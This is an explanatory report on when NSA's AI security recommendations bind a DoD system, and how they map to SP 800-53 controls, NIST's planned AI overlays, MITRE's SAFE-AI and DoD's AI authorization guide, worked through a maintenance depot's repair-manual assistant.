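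If the depot misses the deadline, the official can extend it, or downgrade or revoke the authorization. The official or a successor can also withdraw the condition, but the program manager cannot, even if meeting it would delay the project. Instruction 8500.01 requires authorizing officials to oversee risk in line with direction from Cyber Command and their own component, so they cannot use an ATO to cancel an Army requirement.

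More than one official may decide what a system requires. When a project moves to the command that will use it, that command's authorizing official can accept or reject any risk the project would bring into the environment, according to *Cybersecurity Guidelines for CD&I Projects Development* (CD&I, 2025). CD&I, an office under the Pentagon's special operations secretariat that turns prototypes into fielded equipment, wrote the guidelines for vendors. If the depot wants to connect its assistant to the base network, the network's official could require a practice that the depot's official had considered unnecessary.

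### Policy of a service or command

DoD expects its components to issue their own guidance where their operations or environments call for it. An Army regulation or a command's memorandum could therefore adopt the 2024 sheet, and the duty to follow the sheet would come from that regulation or memorandum.

The owner should closely read the sentence in the policy that adopts the sheet. The sheet is binding if the wording is "systems shall implement", but not if it is "system owners should consult". The policy may cover only new systems, or only language models. It may adopt the sheet of April 15, 2024, or NSA's most recent guidance, which could include the later advice on agents. If it adopts the whole sheet without adding detail, it also adopts the sheet's vague wording.

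The policy can be waived only by whoever issued it or by someone it gives that power. A local authorizing official does not necessarily have this power. The assessor first checks that the policy covers the system and was in force on the date of the assessment. The assessor then tests the required practice or examines the written waiver.

Such a policy may be hard to find. CSIAC's chart groups all component-level directives, instructions, publications and memoranda under one entry, so it will not show whether a particular command has adopted the sheets. The owner has to ask the component's chief information security officer, and also whoever runs the network the system will join, since CD&I warns vendors that security requirements can differ between networks.

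### Contracts and solicitations

A contract can turn advice into a requirement for a vendor, which the Army otherwise has little power to direct. DoD requires its components to put specific security requirements into their contracts. For a service run by an outside company, such as a language model in the vendor's own data center, Instruction 8500.01 also requires the request for proposals to contain enough information for the office to judge how each company would meet the required controls. The office using the service must also ensure that changes affecting security are reported up the chain to Cyber Command.

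None of this requires a contract to mention the AI sheets, and it is unclear whether any DoD contract or solicitation does. Searching a contract for their titles can miss their influence, because a clause can use one of the practices without citing its source. A depot that wants the developer's threat model might write, "The contractor shall deliver a threat model for the system at least 60 days before it enters service." That clause is more useful than one requiring the contractor to "comply with NSA guidance on AI", which could lead to a dispute about which documents count and what compliance means.

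A solicitation, which invites companies to make offers, comes before the contract. A company may have to promise a practice to win the work, but the promise binds it only if it becomes part of the contract. Guidelines for vendors can be even less binding. CD&I recommends that vendors start drafting the security plan by the preliminary design review. Before the next major review, they should settle a detailed plan for implementing the controls, using STIGs, SRGs or the guidelines in SP 800-53. Most of CD&I's guidelines say what a vendor "should" do or "may be required" to do, and CD&I describes them as a foundation to adapt to each project. The vendor's legal duties depend on its contract, but it has a strong practical reason to follow the guidelines, because a prototype that falls short of DoD's requirements may never get an authorization.

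A contract binds the vendor and the security plan binds the depot, so meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. Suppose the plan relies on the vendor to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model. The assessor would ask to see the contract clause and the latest notice, and compare the notice with the date the model changed. If the vendor gave no notice, the depot would have a claim against the vendor, but the assessor would also record a finding against the depot because the safeguard in its plan did not work. The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, can release the vendor from the clause, and the authorizing official can accept the security risk, but neither has the authority to do both.

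### How to tell whether a recommendation binds a system

The owner should take one recommendation at a time, since a system may have to follow one sentence of a sheet and be free to ignore the next. The recommendation should first be specific enough to test. The owner can then ask:

1. **Has anyone with authority over the system ordered it?** Check for CNSS directives if it is a national security system, and for orders and policies from DoD, Cyber Command, the service and the command. Only the issuer, or someone the issuer has named, can waive the requirement.
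2. **Does a STIG, SRG or configuration guide for one of the system's products require it?** The authorizing official can approve a documented exception.
3. **Does the approved security plan promise it?** Include the values and overlays that DoD supplies. The owner can propose a change to the depot's own promises, and the authorizing official has to approve it.
4. **Is it a condition of the ATO, or of permission to join a network?** The official who set the condition can change it.
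5. **Does a contract require it?** If so, it binds the vendor, and the contracting officer can change it. It binds the depot only if the plan relies on it.

The owner should go through all five questions even after answering "yes" to one, because a waiver from one source doesn't lift a requirement that also comes from another. If the Army has ordered two-person control and the depot has also promised it in its plan, the Army's order still applies after the depot removes it from the plan.

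If every answer is "no", the recommendation is only advice for that system. An assessor who records a failure to follow it as a finding should be able to name the requirement the depot has broken. The assessor can still describe the risk. If a single administrator could take the model weights, the authorizing official needs to know that before signing, whether or not any rule forbids it.

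## Matching the recommendations to SP 800-53 controls

A DoD security plan and the assessor's report are both organized by control. When the depot decides to follow a piece of NSA's advice, or learns that it must, the owner needs to match that advice to a control or record that no control covers it. Neither NSA sheet has a table of SP 800-53 controls, so readers have to do the matching themselves.

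### The references in the sheets

The 2024 sheet uses fifteen codes from the Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals. CISA (2023) describes the goals as voluntary practices for businesses and owners of critical infrastructure. The agency first published them in October 2022 and renumbered them five months later to follow the functions, such as Protect and Detect, that NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework uses to group security outcomes.

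The codes NSA put next to its advice sometimes describe it poorly. NSA put 2.E next to its advice on two-person control of model weights, but that goal is about separating administrators' accounts from ordinary ones. A depot could do this and still let one administrator copy the weights. NSA also used 2.E for running models in containers, which has even less to do with accounts. Many of the practices most specific to AI have no code, including inspecting imported models, testing a modified model and evaluating a new version.

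The codes also come from an old edition of the goals. CISA released a new one in December 2025, announced in its *Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025). The goals are still voluntary, and their intended users include defense contractors, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure*. A plan that cites a code from the 2024 sheet should therefore name the older edition.

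The 2025 sheet has no such codes. It refers readers to SP 800-53 for general good practice and again in its advice on access controls, but names no specific control. Its misnumbered reference to SP 800-37 would not help with the match, because that publication covers the authorization procedure.

The center's more recent work is easier to match to controls. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) cites the Cybersecurity Framework throughout. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, also follows the framework's outcomes. NIST publishes tables that link those outcomes to SP 800-53, so an owner can use a framework reference to list candidate controls. But one outcome can link to many controls, and the owner still has to read each one to see whether it requires what the agencies recommend.

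### How to make the match

Many of the recommendations combine several actions, which the owner should separate before matching them to controls. In one sentence, NSA recommends an access control system for model weights, access limited to a set of privileged users, two-person control and two-person integrity. The depot could implement only the first two, but if the plan treats the sentence as one item, the assessor has to give a single answer for all four.

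For each action, the owner next has to find a control that requires it. Control titles can mislead, so the owner has to read each control's text. An SP 800-53 control has a statement of what the organization must do and a discussion that explains the statement and gives examples. If a recommendation resembles only something in the discussion, a system can meet the control without following the recommendation.

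The owner then fills in the blanks in the controls. Where DoD has assigned a value, the depot uses it, though if the value is a list, the depot can usually add to it. The blanks matter a great deal for AI because SP 800-53 seldom mentions models or training data. SI-7, for example, covers only the software, firmware and information that the organization names. If the depot names the operating system but forgets the model file, it can pass SI-7 with a tampered model.

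Anything the controls do not cover goes into the plan as the depot's own requirement, with a test, or into the record of remaining risks for the authorizing official. This is the step people are most likely to skip, because a control number beside a recommendation makes it look finished.

A matching control may also be missing from the system's baseline. For example, provenance (SR-4) and signed components (CM-14) are not in any of NIST's security baselines. The owner should check CNSSI 1253 for the control and, if necessary, add it during tailoring. The plan should also name the release of SP 800-53 it uses. NIST's AI work used release 5.2.0 in January 2026.

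### Twenty recommendations and their closest controls

The ratings in this table are judgments about wording, and no agency has endorsed them. "Full" means the controls require the action once the system owner has chosen suitable values for their organization-defined parameters. "Partial" means the controls require only part of the action, or something weaker. "None" means a system could meet every control in the catalog without the action being taken.

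| Recommendation | Sheet | Closest controls | Match | What the controls leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require two people to open or replace model weights | 2024 | AC-3(2), CM-5(4) | Full | Which actions count, such as copying |
| Encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module | 2024 | SC-28(1), SC-28(3) | Full | Nothing, if the owner selects hardware storage for keys |
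| Get a threat model from the developer | 2024 | SA-11(2) | Full | What to do without a contract |
| Inspect imported models in a separate zone | 2024 | CM-4(1), SI-3 | Partial | Scanners designed for model files |
| Check hashes and signatures on model files | 2024 | SI-7(1), SI-7(6), CM-14 | Full | Whether weights are software |
| Prepare automated rollbacks | 2024 | CM-2(3), CP-10 | Partial | Automation |
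| Validate and sanitize all input | 2024 | SI-10 | Partial | What counts as valid free text |
| Log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors | 2024 | AU-2, AU-3(1), AU-12 | Full | Which events and details to record |
| Require multifactor authentication for administrators | 2024 | IA-2(1) | Full | Nothing |
| Have outside experts attack the finished system | 2024 | CA-8, CA-8(1) | Partial | Whether the testers must come from outside |
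| Evaluate a new model version before using it | 2024 | CM-3(2), CM-4 | Partial | Limits for accuracy and performance |
| Delete leftover models and keys automatically | 2024 | SI-12(3), SC-12, MP-6 | Partial | Automation, and deletion as soon as a process ends |
| Record where data came from and how it changed | 2025 | SR-4 | Full | Whether the record includes training data |
| Sign data and every revision, using quantum-resistant methods | 2025 | AU-10(1), SC-13 | Full | Which signature method to use |
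| Encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing | 2025 | SC-28(1), SC-8(1) | Partial | Encryption during processing |
| Give output the same classification as input | 2025 | AC-16 | Partial | The rule for choosing a label |
| Erase drives before reusing them | 2025 | MP-6 | Full | Which erasure method to use |
| Require suppliers to certify their training data | 2025 | SA-4 | Partial | Whether the contract asks for a certificate |
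| Monitor for data drift | 2025 | CA-7 | None | The whole practice |
| Add clean data to outnumber poisoned examples | 2025 | No close control | None | The whole practice |

Nine recommendations have a full match in SP 800-53, nine have a partial match, and two have none. Most of the fully matched recommendations protect files, keys or accounts. For these purposes, model weights can be treated like any other valuable file, and the catalog has many controls for protecting those.

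In several of the partial matches, NSA recommends more than the control requires. For example, CA-8(1) requires independent testers, which might include an impartial team from elsewhere in the Army, whereas NSA recommends external experts. The depot can close this gap by specifying testers "from outside the Army" in its plan. The gap in SI-10 is harder to close, because the control relies on a definition of valid input and a mechanic's questions have no fixed format.

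The entry for hashes and signatures depends on whether a model's weights count as software or data. SI-7 covers both software and information, so it applies either way. CM-14 prevents the installation of unsigned components but covers only software and firmware. An owner could argue that weights are data and that CM-14 does not apply to them, although NSA describes models as software in the 2024 sheet. The depot can avoid the argument by naming the weights file in CM-14's blank for covered components.

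A full match is also no proof that the practice works: a signed model with a backdoor can meet SI-7 and CM-14 perfectly.

### A clean match: two-person control

AC-3(2) requires the system to enforce dual authorization for the privileged commands or other actions that the organization lists. In its discussion of the control, NIST also calls this "two-person control," the same term the recommendation uses. CM-5(4) requires dual authorization for changes to chosen components and system information.

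The depot can fill in the blanks almost directly from NSA's advice:

- AC-3(2): opening, copying or exporting the weights of the repair-manual assistant, including from a backup
- CM-5(4): the weights file, and the settings that determine which weights the server loads

Without the words "including from a backup", an administrator who could not open the weights on the server might restore last night's copy somewhere else. The owner also has to decide how the server loads the model if it restarts at night, when two people may not be available. The depot could let the program that runs the model read the file automatically but require two people whenever a person accesses it. It would have to protect that program's account, because anyone who could log in with it would bypass the control.

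Two-person integrity, which NSA recommends alongside two-person control, requires more than a second approval. A second administrator who approves every request without reading it satisfies the mechanism but is unlikely to notice a colleague installing the wrong file. In its discussion of CM-5(4), NIST expects both people to have the skill to judge whether a change is correct. Since this expectation appears only in the discussion, the depot should include it in the plan. For example, the second person could compare the new file's hash with the approved one before agreeing to the change.

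The assessor can then test each action on the list. If it takes two administrators to open, copy, export or replace the weights, the depot has followed NSA's recommendation and met both controls.

### A match that depends on the blanks: logging

AU-2 requires the organization to choose which types of events to log. AU-12 requires the system to record those events on the components the organization names. AU-3 sets the minimum contents of a record, including what happened, when, and who was involved. AU-3(1) adds any other information the organization specifies.

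None of these controls mentions a model's inputs or outputs, so the depot could fill in every blank in them without following the recommendation. If it reused the list of events from its parts database, the log might show that a mechanic signed in to the assistant at 9:02 and left at 9:40, but it would not show that the mechanic asked about a brake line or that the assistant recommended the wrong one.

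| Blank | A value that misses NSA's advice | A value that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Event types (AU-2) | Logins, account changes and use of administrator rights | The same, plus every question, answer, manual lookup and model error |
| Extra details (AU-3(1)) | None | The text of the question and answer, the manual pages retrieved and the model version |
| Components (AU-12) | The operating system and database | The same, plus the program that runs the model |

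In the right-hand column, the depot interprets "intermediate states" as the manual pages. The plan should record this interpretation so that the assessor tests against it.

An assessor who sees the values in the middle column can still challenge them under AU-2, which also requires the organization to explain why the events it chose to log are adequate for investigating incidents afterward. Suppose someone plants an instruction in a repair manual and the assistant starts recommending the wrong parts. Investigators would need the questions, the answers and the manual pages to work out what happened, and a list of logins would be nearly useless. If the depot cannot explain how it would investigate such an incident without those records, the assessor has a good argument for an AU-2 finding. The finding would rest on the weak explanation, so the assessor would not need to claim that the 2024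 sheet is binding.

### No real match: drift monitoring

If the depot's trucks moved from Germany to a desert and its brake-wear model became less accurate, that would be the kind of drift NSA wants organizations to monitor for.

Three controls look relevant but do not fit this case. SI-4 requires monitoring for attacks and unauthorized use, and there has been no attack. SI-7 requires detecting unauthorized changes, and the model file's hash still matches that of the file the depot approved. CM-4 requires the depot to analyze changes to the system before making them, and it has made none.

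The best candidate for drift monitoring is CA-7, on continuous monitoring, which has the organization choose metrics for the system and track them over time. An owner could make the error in the brake predictions one of these metrics. This is a sensible way to include drift monitoring in the plan, because the depot already reports its CA-7 results regularly. But CA-7 doesn't require anyone to watch for drift. It is meant to track security and privacy risks and whether controls still work, so a depot could satisfy it with only metrics such as unpatched servers and failed logins.

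The gap exists because SP 800-53 is a catalog of security and privacy controls, and in security, integrity mainly means that nobody has improperly changed or destroyed information. The brake model still has integrity in this sense, even though it has become less and less useful.

The depot therefore has to write its own requirement. It could say: "On the first working day of each month, staff compare predicted and actual pad life for every pad replaced in the previous month. If the average error exceeds 15%, they stop using the predictions until they find the cause." SP 800-53A has no ready-made test for this, but an assessor could ask for the last twelve comparisons, recalculate one, and check what staff did whenever the error exceeded 15%. The depot would need a reason for choosing 15%, such as the cost of replacing a pad early and the danger of replacing one late.

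The recommendation to evaluate a new version of a model raises a similar problem, although controls cover part of it. CM-3(2) requires the organization to test and validate a change before completing it, and CM-4 requires it to consider the effects on security and privacy. Neither sets a minimum for accuracy. If the old assistant answered 95 of 100 test questions correctly and the new one answers 80, the depot could test the new one, document the result, install it and still satisfy both controls. The depot should set the passing score before it sees the result, because pressure to meet a vendor's deadline could lead it to accept 80.

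### NIST's planned overlays

NIST is developing overlays for several kinds of AI to address part of this problem. An overlay is a published set of control adjustments for a whole class of systems. The project's web page is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project was known as COSAiS until October 20, 2026, when NIST renamed it COSIS to follow the government's new terminology.

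The work is behind schedule. NIST aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline instead and moved the target for the first drafts to the quarter that ended in June. The project page, which NIST updated in October, has the outline and a concept paper from August 2025 but no draft overlay.

NIST (2026) plans five volumes in the outline:

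| Volume | Subject |
|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and groups of agents |

It expects to finish all of them in 2027 if it has the resources. The outline covers only predictive AI. In one of its two examples, which is close to the depot's brake model, an organization uses sensor data to predict equipment failures, creates work orders automatically and updates the model based on the maintenance actually needed. The other example is a system that screens job applicants. The depot's repair-manual assistant generates text, so the depot will have to wait for IR 8605B to cover it.

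NIST starts from the attacks in its 2025 classification of attacks on machine learning instead of from recommendations. It finds controls that address those attacks and adapts them to the example. For each control, it lists the relevant stages of the model's life, any assumptions and the identifiers of the attacks. According to NIST (2026), the draft of the classification's new edition concentrates on attacks on agents, so the identifiers may need updating before the overlays are final.

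The outline covers eleven controls in detail and lists another 48 that NIST might include. NIST does not propose changing what any of the eleven requires. For ten of them, it proposes only additions to the discussion. For RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, it also suggests filling in the blank for frequency so that organizations scan when they deploy the system, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

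This limits how much the outline would help with the gaps in the table, even if NIST adopted all of it. NIST's proposed discussion of CM-4 mentions drift as something that a small configuration change could introduce. That is useful to someone about to change a setting, but it wouldn't make the depot check a model that nobody has changed.

SA-15(1), on quality metrics, comes closer to requiring a minimum accuracy. It requires the developer to define metrics and show that its product meets them. NIST proposes to add that organizations are not expected to deploy a model that fails its metrics, and suggests measures of trust and reliability for the training data and algorithms. The depot could use this control to require an accuracy score from a vendor. However, NIST applies it to training and deployment but not to maintenance, when most updates arrive.

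The outline assumes that an organization has categorized its AI system as moderate and implemented NIST's moderate baseline. NIST asked reviewers whether that assumption was right. The assumption doesn't fit DoD well, because DoD systems start from CNSSI 1253 and rate confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. An owner who used the overlay would have to check whether the controls NIST assumes are in the depot's plan.

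NIST lets each organization decide how many of the overlays' suggestions to use. An overlay would bind the depot only if DoD or another body with authority adopted it. DoD has also published control tables for AI systems, and these relate more directly to its authorization procedure.

### MITRE's SAFE-AI

The fullest research mapping is *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. *SAFE-AI* recommends 100 controls for the security plan of any system that uses AI. It divides a system into four parts: the environment, the AI platform, the models and the data. For each threat, it lists the controls that apply to each part and describes the risk that remains.

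The threats come largely from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of methods for attacking AI systems. For example, the mapping for data poisoning includes SI-4 and SI-10 for the data itself and SC-7, which covers network boundaries, for the environment. The remaining risk is that the data the organization treats as correct may be incomplete or unrepresentative, so checking new data against it may not help.

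The most practical part for an assessor is a long set of interview questions with sample answers. For SI-7, the assessor asks which tools check the integrity of the AI models and what the organization does when those tools find an unauthorized change. Both questions follow the control closely. The sample answers are templates with placeholders for "[tools]" and "[actions]", so the assessor still has to decide whether a particular tool is good enough.

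Assessors should compare the questions with the controls before using them. Under AC-7, which limits failed login attempts, Kressel and colleagues ask how many sessions a user can have open at once and when the system disconnects inactive users. Those questions belong to other controls, and none under AC-7 covers how many wrong passwords the system allows. The questions about the origin of datasets are under SR-1, on supply chain policy, with a reference to SR-4. An assessor who looked only under SR-4 would find questions about platforms and models but none about training data.

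SAFE-AI was written with civilian systems in mind. Some of its examples concern a Google product for reading scanned documents and forms that reach the Internal Revenue Service. Most of the controls apply just as well to a depot, but the mapping does not use CNSSI 1253 or DoD's assigned values. It shows which of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines include each control, and SR-4 and CM-14 are in none of them.

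### Where the mappings agree

| Subject | Closest controls | NIST | Kressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person control | AC-3(2), CM-5(4) | AC-3 and CM-5, without dual authorization | AC-3 and CM-5, without dual authorization |
| Integrity of model files | SI-7, CM-14 | SI-7 | SI-7, CM-14 |
| Provenance | SR-4 | SR-4 | SR-4 |
| Input validation | SI-10 | SI-10 and two enhancements | SI-10 |
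| Logging | AU-2, AU-3(1), AU-12 | AU-2 | AU-2, AU-3 |
| Penetration testing | CA-8 | CA-8 | CA-8 |
| Threat model from the developer | SA-11(2) | SA-11(2) | Not among the 100 controls |
| Deletion | MP-6, SI-12(3) | Neither | Neither |
| Drift | None | A mention under CM-4 | A remaining risk |

The three matches agree most closely on integrity (SI-7), provenance (SR-4), input validation (SI-10) and penetration testing (CA-8). An owner who chooses these four is unlikely to face much argument over the choice, but may still face some over how to fill in the controls' blanks.

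All three also treat drift as at least partly outside the catalog. Kressel and colleagues describe it as a risk that remains after an organization applies their controls for bias. They also advise regular testing for drift, but they do not identify a control that specifically requires such testing. Two separate teams looked for controls that address AI risks and neither found a good one for drift, so it is less likely that the depot's owner has overlooked a suitable control.

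It is more surprising that the two mappings omit the controls for two-person control. Kressel and colleagues warn repeatedly that access controls do not deal with insiders, and they recommend separation of duties and least privilege. Separation of duties gives different jobs to different people, but whoever manages the weights may still be able to copy them alone. Dual authorization, AC-3(2), is designed to prevent that. NIST describes its list as incomplete, so it may add this control later. Until then, an owner who relies only on these two mappings could leave out one of the clearest matches for NSA's advice.

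The absence of MP-6 probably matters less, because erasing drives is ordinary practice for all systems and NIST assumes that organizations have already implemented its moderate baseline. Kressel and colleagues ask whether the organization destroys retired models and data, but they put the question under AC-4(25), which concerns cleaning information as it moves between security domains. MP-6 and SI-12(3) fit the question better.

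Neither mapping cites the NSA sheets. SAFE-AI, published a year after the 2024 sheet and a month before the 2025 one, includes neither in its nine references. NIST's outline does not mention them either, and the project page lists other NIST publications as sources. The depot can therefore cite the mappings as evidence that SI-7 or SR-4 is relevant to AI, but not as evidence that meeting the control satisfies NSA's recommendation. The owner has to make that argument in the plan for each action, and the assessor may disagree.

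## The Pentagon's procedure for authorizing an AI system

DoD's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* is the closest public document to an official procedure for authorizing an AI system. It explains how to take a system through authorization and includes DoD's own control tables for AI. The first version is dated July 2, 2024, and the second July 14, 2025.

### How much of the guide is optional

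DoD describes the guide's contents as "tailoring guidance and best practices". Each office applies the listed controls it judges appropriate and feasible for its system. The guide does not apply retroactively, though DoD wants offices to use it in their annual control reviews.

Some parts of the guide are still binding because they repeat rules from elsewhere. DoD usually marks these parts by citing the source, as in "Consistent with DoDI 8510.01". Leaving out a control that appears only in the guide's tables is a tailoring choice, but the depot would violate that instruction if it ran its repair-manual assistant without an authorization.

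A citation doesn't always mean that something is required, though. In one passage DoD writes that system owners "need to use" the AI scanning tools in an online catalog. It cites an instruction on protecting technology just before this, but does so to explain why its research and engineering office provides such tools. An owner would have to read the instruction to find out whether using them is compulsory.

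The looseness seems deliberate. David McKeown, then DoD's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network in 2024 that his office had developed an AI overlay that was less "prescriptive" than others and "a little bit more vague about what to look for". He was probably describing the guide or a draft of it.

### One authorization for two parts

DoD divides an AI system into an infrastructure layer and a model. The infrastructure layer is the server or cloud service that hosts the model, along with its storage and network. It goes through the seven steps and needs an ATO. The model doesn't need an ATO and instead goes through Assess and Incorporate, a version of Assess Only that DoD uses for a component that will become part of an authorized system. The detailed instructions are on the Knowledge Service.

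For the depot's assistant, the server is the infrastructure layer and the language model is the component. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. **Categorize.** The owner identifies what information the system will hold and follows it through its life, including training data and the model's output. DoD recommends checking at every reauthorization, if not sooner, whether the output calls for a different rating.
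2. **Acquire.** The office puts security requirements into the contract and gets documents on where the data came from and how reliable it is. It starts a data security plan before it buys anything.
3. **Assess the model.** The cybersecurity team and the data scientists scan and test the model on authorized infrastructure.
4. **Submit.** The model's evidence goes into the infrastructure's authorization package. The control assessor reviews the whole package before the authorizing official sees it.
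5. **Monitor.** The team reviews controls at least once a year and runs the scans that Cyber Command orders.
6. **Dispose.** When the system retires, the office destroys the model's weights, data, test results and containers along with everything else.

In the first step, DoD asks only for a review, whereas NSA recommends giving output the same classification as input. However, DoD also tells teams to consider whether harmless records become sensitive when combined, a case that NSA's rule doesn't handle well.

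The third step can repeat. If a scan of the server finds a high or critical weakness, administrators fix it, and the data scientists retest the model in case the fix has changed how it runs. If nobody can fix the weakness before deployment, the authorizing official can refuse the authorization or justify the risk in the POA&M.

The official can accept an unmonitored AI system only with a written justification in the POA&M and an exception to policy. DoD also warns that an adversary can make monitoring expensive by flooding a system with junk queries.

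If the assistant exchanges data with a system outside its authorization boundary, such as the truck-parts database, the depot also needs an interconnection security agreement, which describes what each system will do. One purpose of the agreement is to keep the network's defenders from mistaking the assistant's queries for an intruder's.

### What evidence the model needs

DoD mentions the model's evidence in several places in the guide, and an owner has to put the list together:

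- the results of the Assess Only assessment
- a software bill of materials, which lists the software components, where one applies
- the source of the model and the acquisition documents
- the model's training background
- scan results
- results from security tests and from tests of how well the model works
- change management records

The items vary a lot in how much they reveal about AI. A vulnerability scan compares software with a catalog of known flaws, so it may find an outdated library the model depends on, but not a backdoor introduced during training. The training background is more relevant to backdoors, but DoD does not specify how detailed it must be, so one assessor might accept a vendor's two-paragraph summary that another would reject.

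DoD acknowledges there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to what evidence is sufficient. It advises teams to work out with the authorizing official what must be shown at each checkpoint before a model moves to the next stage. The depot should do this before it signs a contract, while it can still ask the vendor for more evidence.

According to the guide, authorizing officials "are not responsible for model performance", but performance figures should inform their decisions. This distinction is hard to maintain. If the assistant recommends the wrong brake part in one answer out of twenty, the official is not answerable for the error rate but is still answerable for putting the system on the network, and will want to know whether a tampered manual could raise the rate.

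### When a new model needs a new authorization

Suppose the assistant has had its ATO for eight months when the vendor releases a better model. DoD says that adding a model to an approved system "will typically not require a new system authorization". The depot runs the new model through Assess Only, scans it and adds the evidence to the package. The authorizing official then decides whether the system needs a new authorization decision. If the system's risk posture has changed, it "should need" one.

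DoD does not define a change in risk posture, so the official has a lot of discretion. Switching to a newer model that uses the same manuals to help the same mechanics would probably not count as a change, but letting the new model place orders in the parts database probably would, because an error could then cause a purchase without a mechanic noticing.

The guide also does not specify whether a retrained model counts as a new one, although DoD considers it "key" to define the conditions for retraining before a system goes into service. If the depot retrained its brake-wear model every month and each version counted as new, the depot would need twelve assessments a year. It would be sensible for the official to approve a fixed set of tests in advance. Versions that passed would go into service with a note in the record, and any that failed would wait for a full review.

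In the longer term, DoD may use continuous authorization, in which a system keeps its authorization to operate (ATO) as long as it meets standards for monitoring and active defense. According to the 2025 guide, DoD was still working on the criteria for AI systems.

### On a server, in a cloud, in a weapon or at the edge

The model goes through Assess Only in all of these settings. What differs is the authorization for whatever hosts it.

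| Where the model runs | How the host gets its approval | What else applies |
|---|---|---|
| The organization's own server | The seven steps | STIGs and SRGs for the server's products |
| A cloud service | DoD's security requirements guide for cloud computing | Extra controls for information that is not public |
| A weapon, including an autonomous vehicle | The seven steps | The requirements guide for control systems, and DoD's policy on autonomous weapons |
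| An edge device, such as a tablet used in the field | Its own authorization, or Assess Only as part of a larger system | The model's evidence goes into whichever package covers the device |

The approval a cloud service needs depends largely on how sensitive its data is. FedRAMP is the federal program that approves cloud services for government use. DoD accepts a FedRAMP approval without additional controls only for public information. The depot's maintenance records are not public, so a cloud provider would have to meet additional DoD controls to hold them. DISA can issue a provisional authorization for such a service, which the depot's authorizing official can build on. Neither approval covers a model that the depot later installs on the service.

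For weapons, DoD points to its policy on autonomy, 3000.09. The guide calls this document an instruction in one place and a directive in several others, and the reference list lists it as a directive, so an office copying the citation should check it.

Purchased models follow the same authorization route as other models. DoD addresses purchasing at the acquisition stage, where the guide warns of poisoned datasets, compromised hardware and vulnerable vendor systems. Suppliers must meet the same security standards as the organization that will use the system, a requirement that works best with a contract. The guide doesn't advise offices that download an open-weight model from a developer they have never dealt with, or whose supplier won't discuss the model's training data.

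If the purchased model will run on a national security system, the office also has CNSS Directive 505 to check. The directive, which CSIAC lists in a March 2025 edition, requires the owners of those systems to run programs for managing supply chain risk. The guide's references do not include it.

### The control tables

Appendix B of the guide has a pair of tables for each of four stages in a system's life. The first table in each pair lists threats, and the second lists controls from CNSSI 1253. Most of the threats come from ATLAS, the MITRE catalog that SAFE-AI also uses. These are the totals, counting each enhancement as a separate control:

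| Stage | Threats | Controls | Marked for infrastructure | Marked for models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and acquisition | 1 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Development | 4 | 201 | 95 | 187 |
| Deployment and use | 23 | 122 | 70 | 105 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Many of the 343 entries are repeats, because a control such as AC-3 appears at more than one stage. DoD calls the appendix a "reasonable starting point" and does not present it as complete.

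Threats and controls are only loosely paired. For deployment, all 23 threats share one paragraph of advice, which tells organizations to secure the environment and cites five DoD policies. The 122 controls follow in a separate list. An assessor has to work out which controls protect against any one of these threats, such as model inversion, whereas SAFE-AI matches controls to each threat.

Some of the 23 listed threats aren't really threats. "Verify Attack" is a step an attacker takes while preparing, and "ML-Enabled Product or Service" is a way of reaching a model. The guide lists "Injection Attacks" but does not mention prompt injection by name or cover AI agents. The 2026 guidance on agents that NSA co-authored would help the depot more with both.

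The differences between the infrastructure and model columns mostly make sense. The infrastructure column covers physical access, contingency planning and cryptographic key management, while provenance (SR-4) is in the model column. The model column is much longer, partly because DoD put SA-8, the control on engineering principles, and all 33 of its enhancements there. These make up a sixth of the development table. They include "Reduced Complexity" and "Clear Abstraction", which are hard to apply to a language model that the depot bought and cannot redesign.

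A blank in the infrastructure column does not exempt the server from a control. In the deployment table, multifactor authentication for privileged accounts (IA-2(1)) is marked only under models, although administrators log in to the server. This is probably because the server already has to meet its own CNSSI 1253 baseline. The model column seems to be for assessing models through Assess Only, since the main change in version 2 was to add controls for those assessments. An owner should therefore read the infrastructure column as a set of priorities on top of the baseline.

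The same caution applies to controls missing from the deployment table. The table lists nothing from the audit family (AU), so AU-2, the control for choosing which events to log, appears only under development. A deployed server would normally get AU-2 from its baseline, but readers won't find a reminder in the guide to log the questions mechanics ask the assistant.

### The guide and the NSA sheets

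The guide does not mention either NSA sheet. Its first version appeared eleven weeks after the 2024 sheet. The second appeared almost eight weeks after the 2025 sheet and cites an executive order of June 6, 2025, so its references were updated after NSA published that sheet. DoD has not explained the omission, which may reflect a disagreement, a preference for citing rules over advice, or an oversight.

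The only NSA document on the list is Policy Manual 9-12, which covers how to sanitize and destroy storage devices. DoD writes that disposal "must" adhere to it. DoD could have adopted the AI sheets in the same way, by naming them and stating which activity "must" follow them.

No later version of the guide is publicly known. The DoW CIO's library still listed it in July 2026 without a version number.

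Much of the guide's advice agrees with NSA's, for example on controlling access to training data and recording where the data came from. An office that followed both would find few contradictions. Problems arise if it follows only the guide and assumes that doing so also satisfies NSA's sheets, as three recommendations show.

The guide mentions model weights only once, in the paragraph on disposal. Its tables include CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve changes, but only under development. They omit AC-3(2), which could also require two people to approve opening or copying the weights. If the depot buys a finished model and works from the deployment table, it could apply all 122 controls and still let one administrator copy the weights onto a drive.

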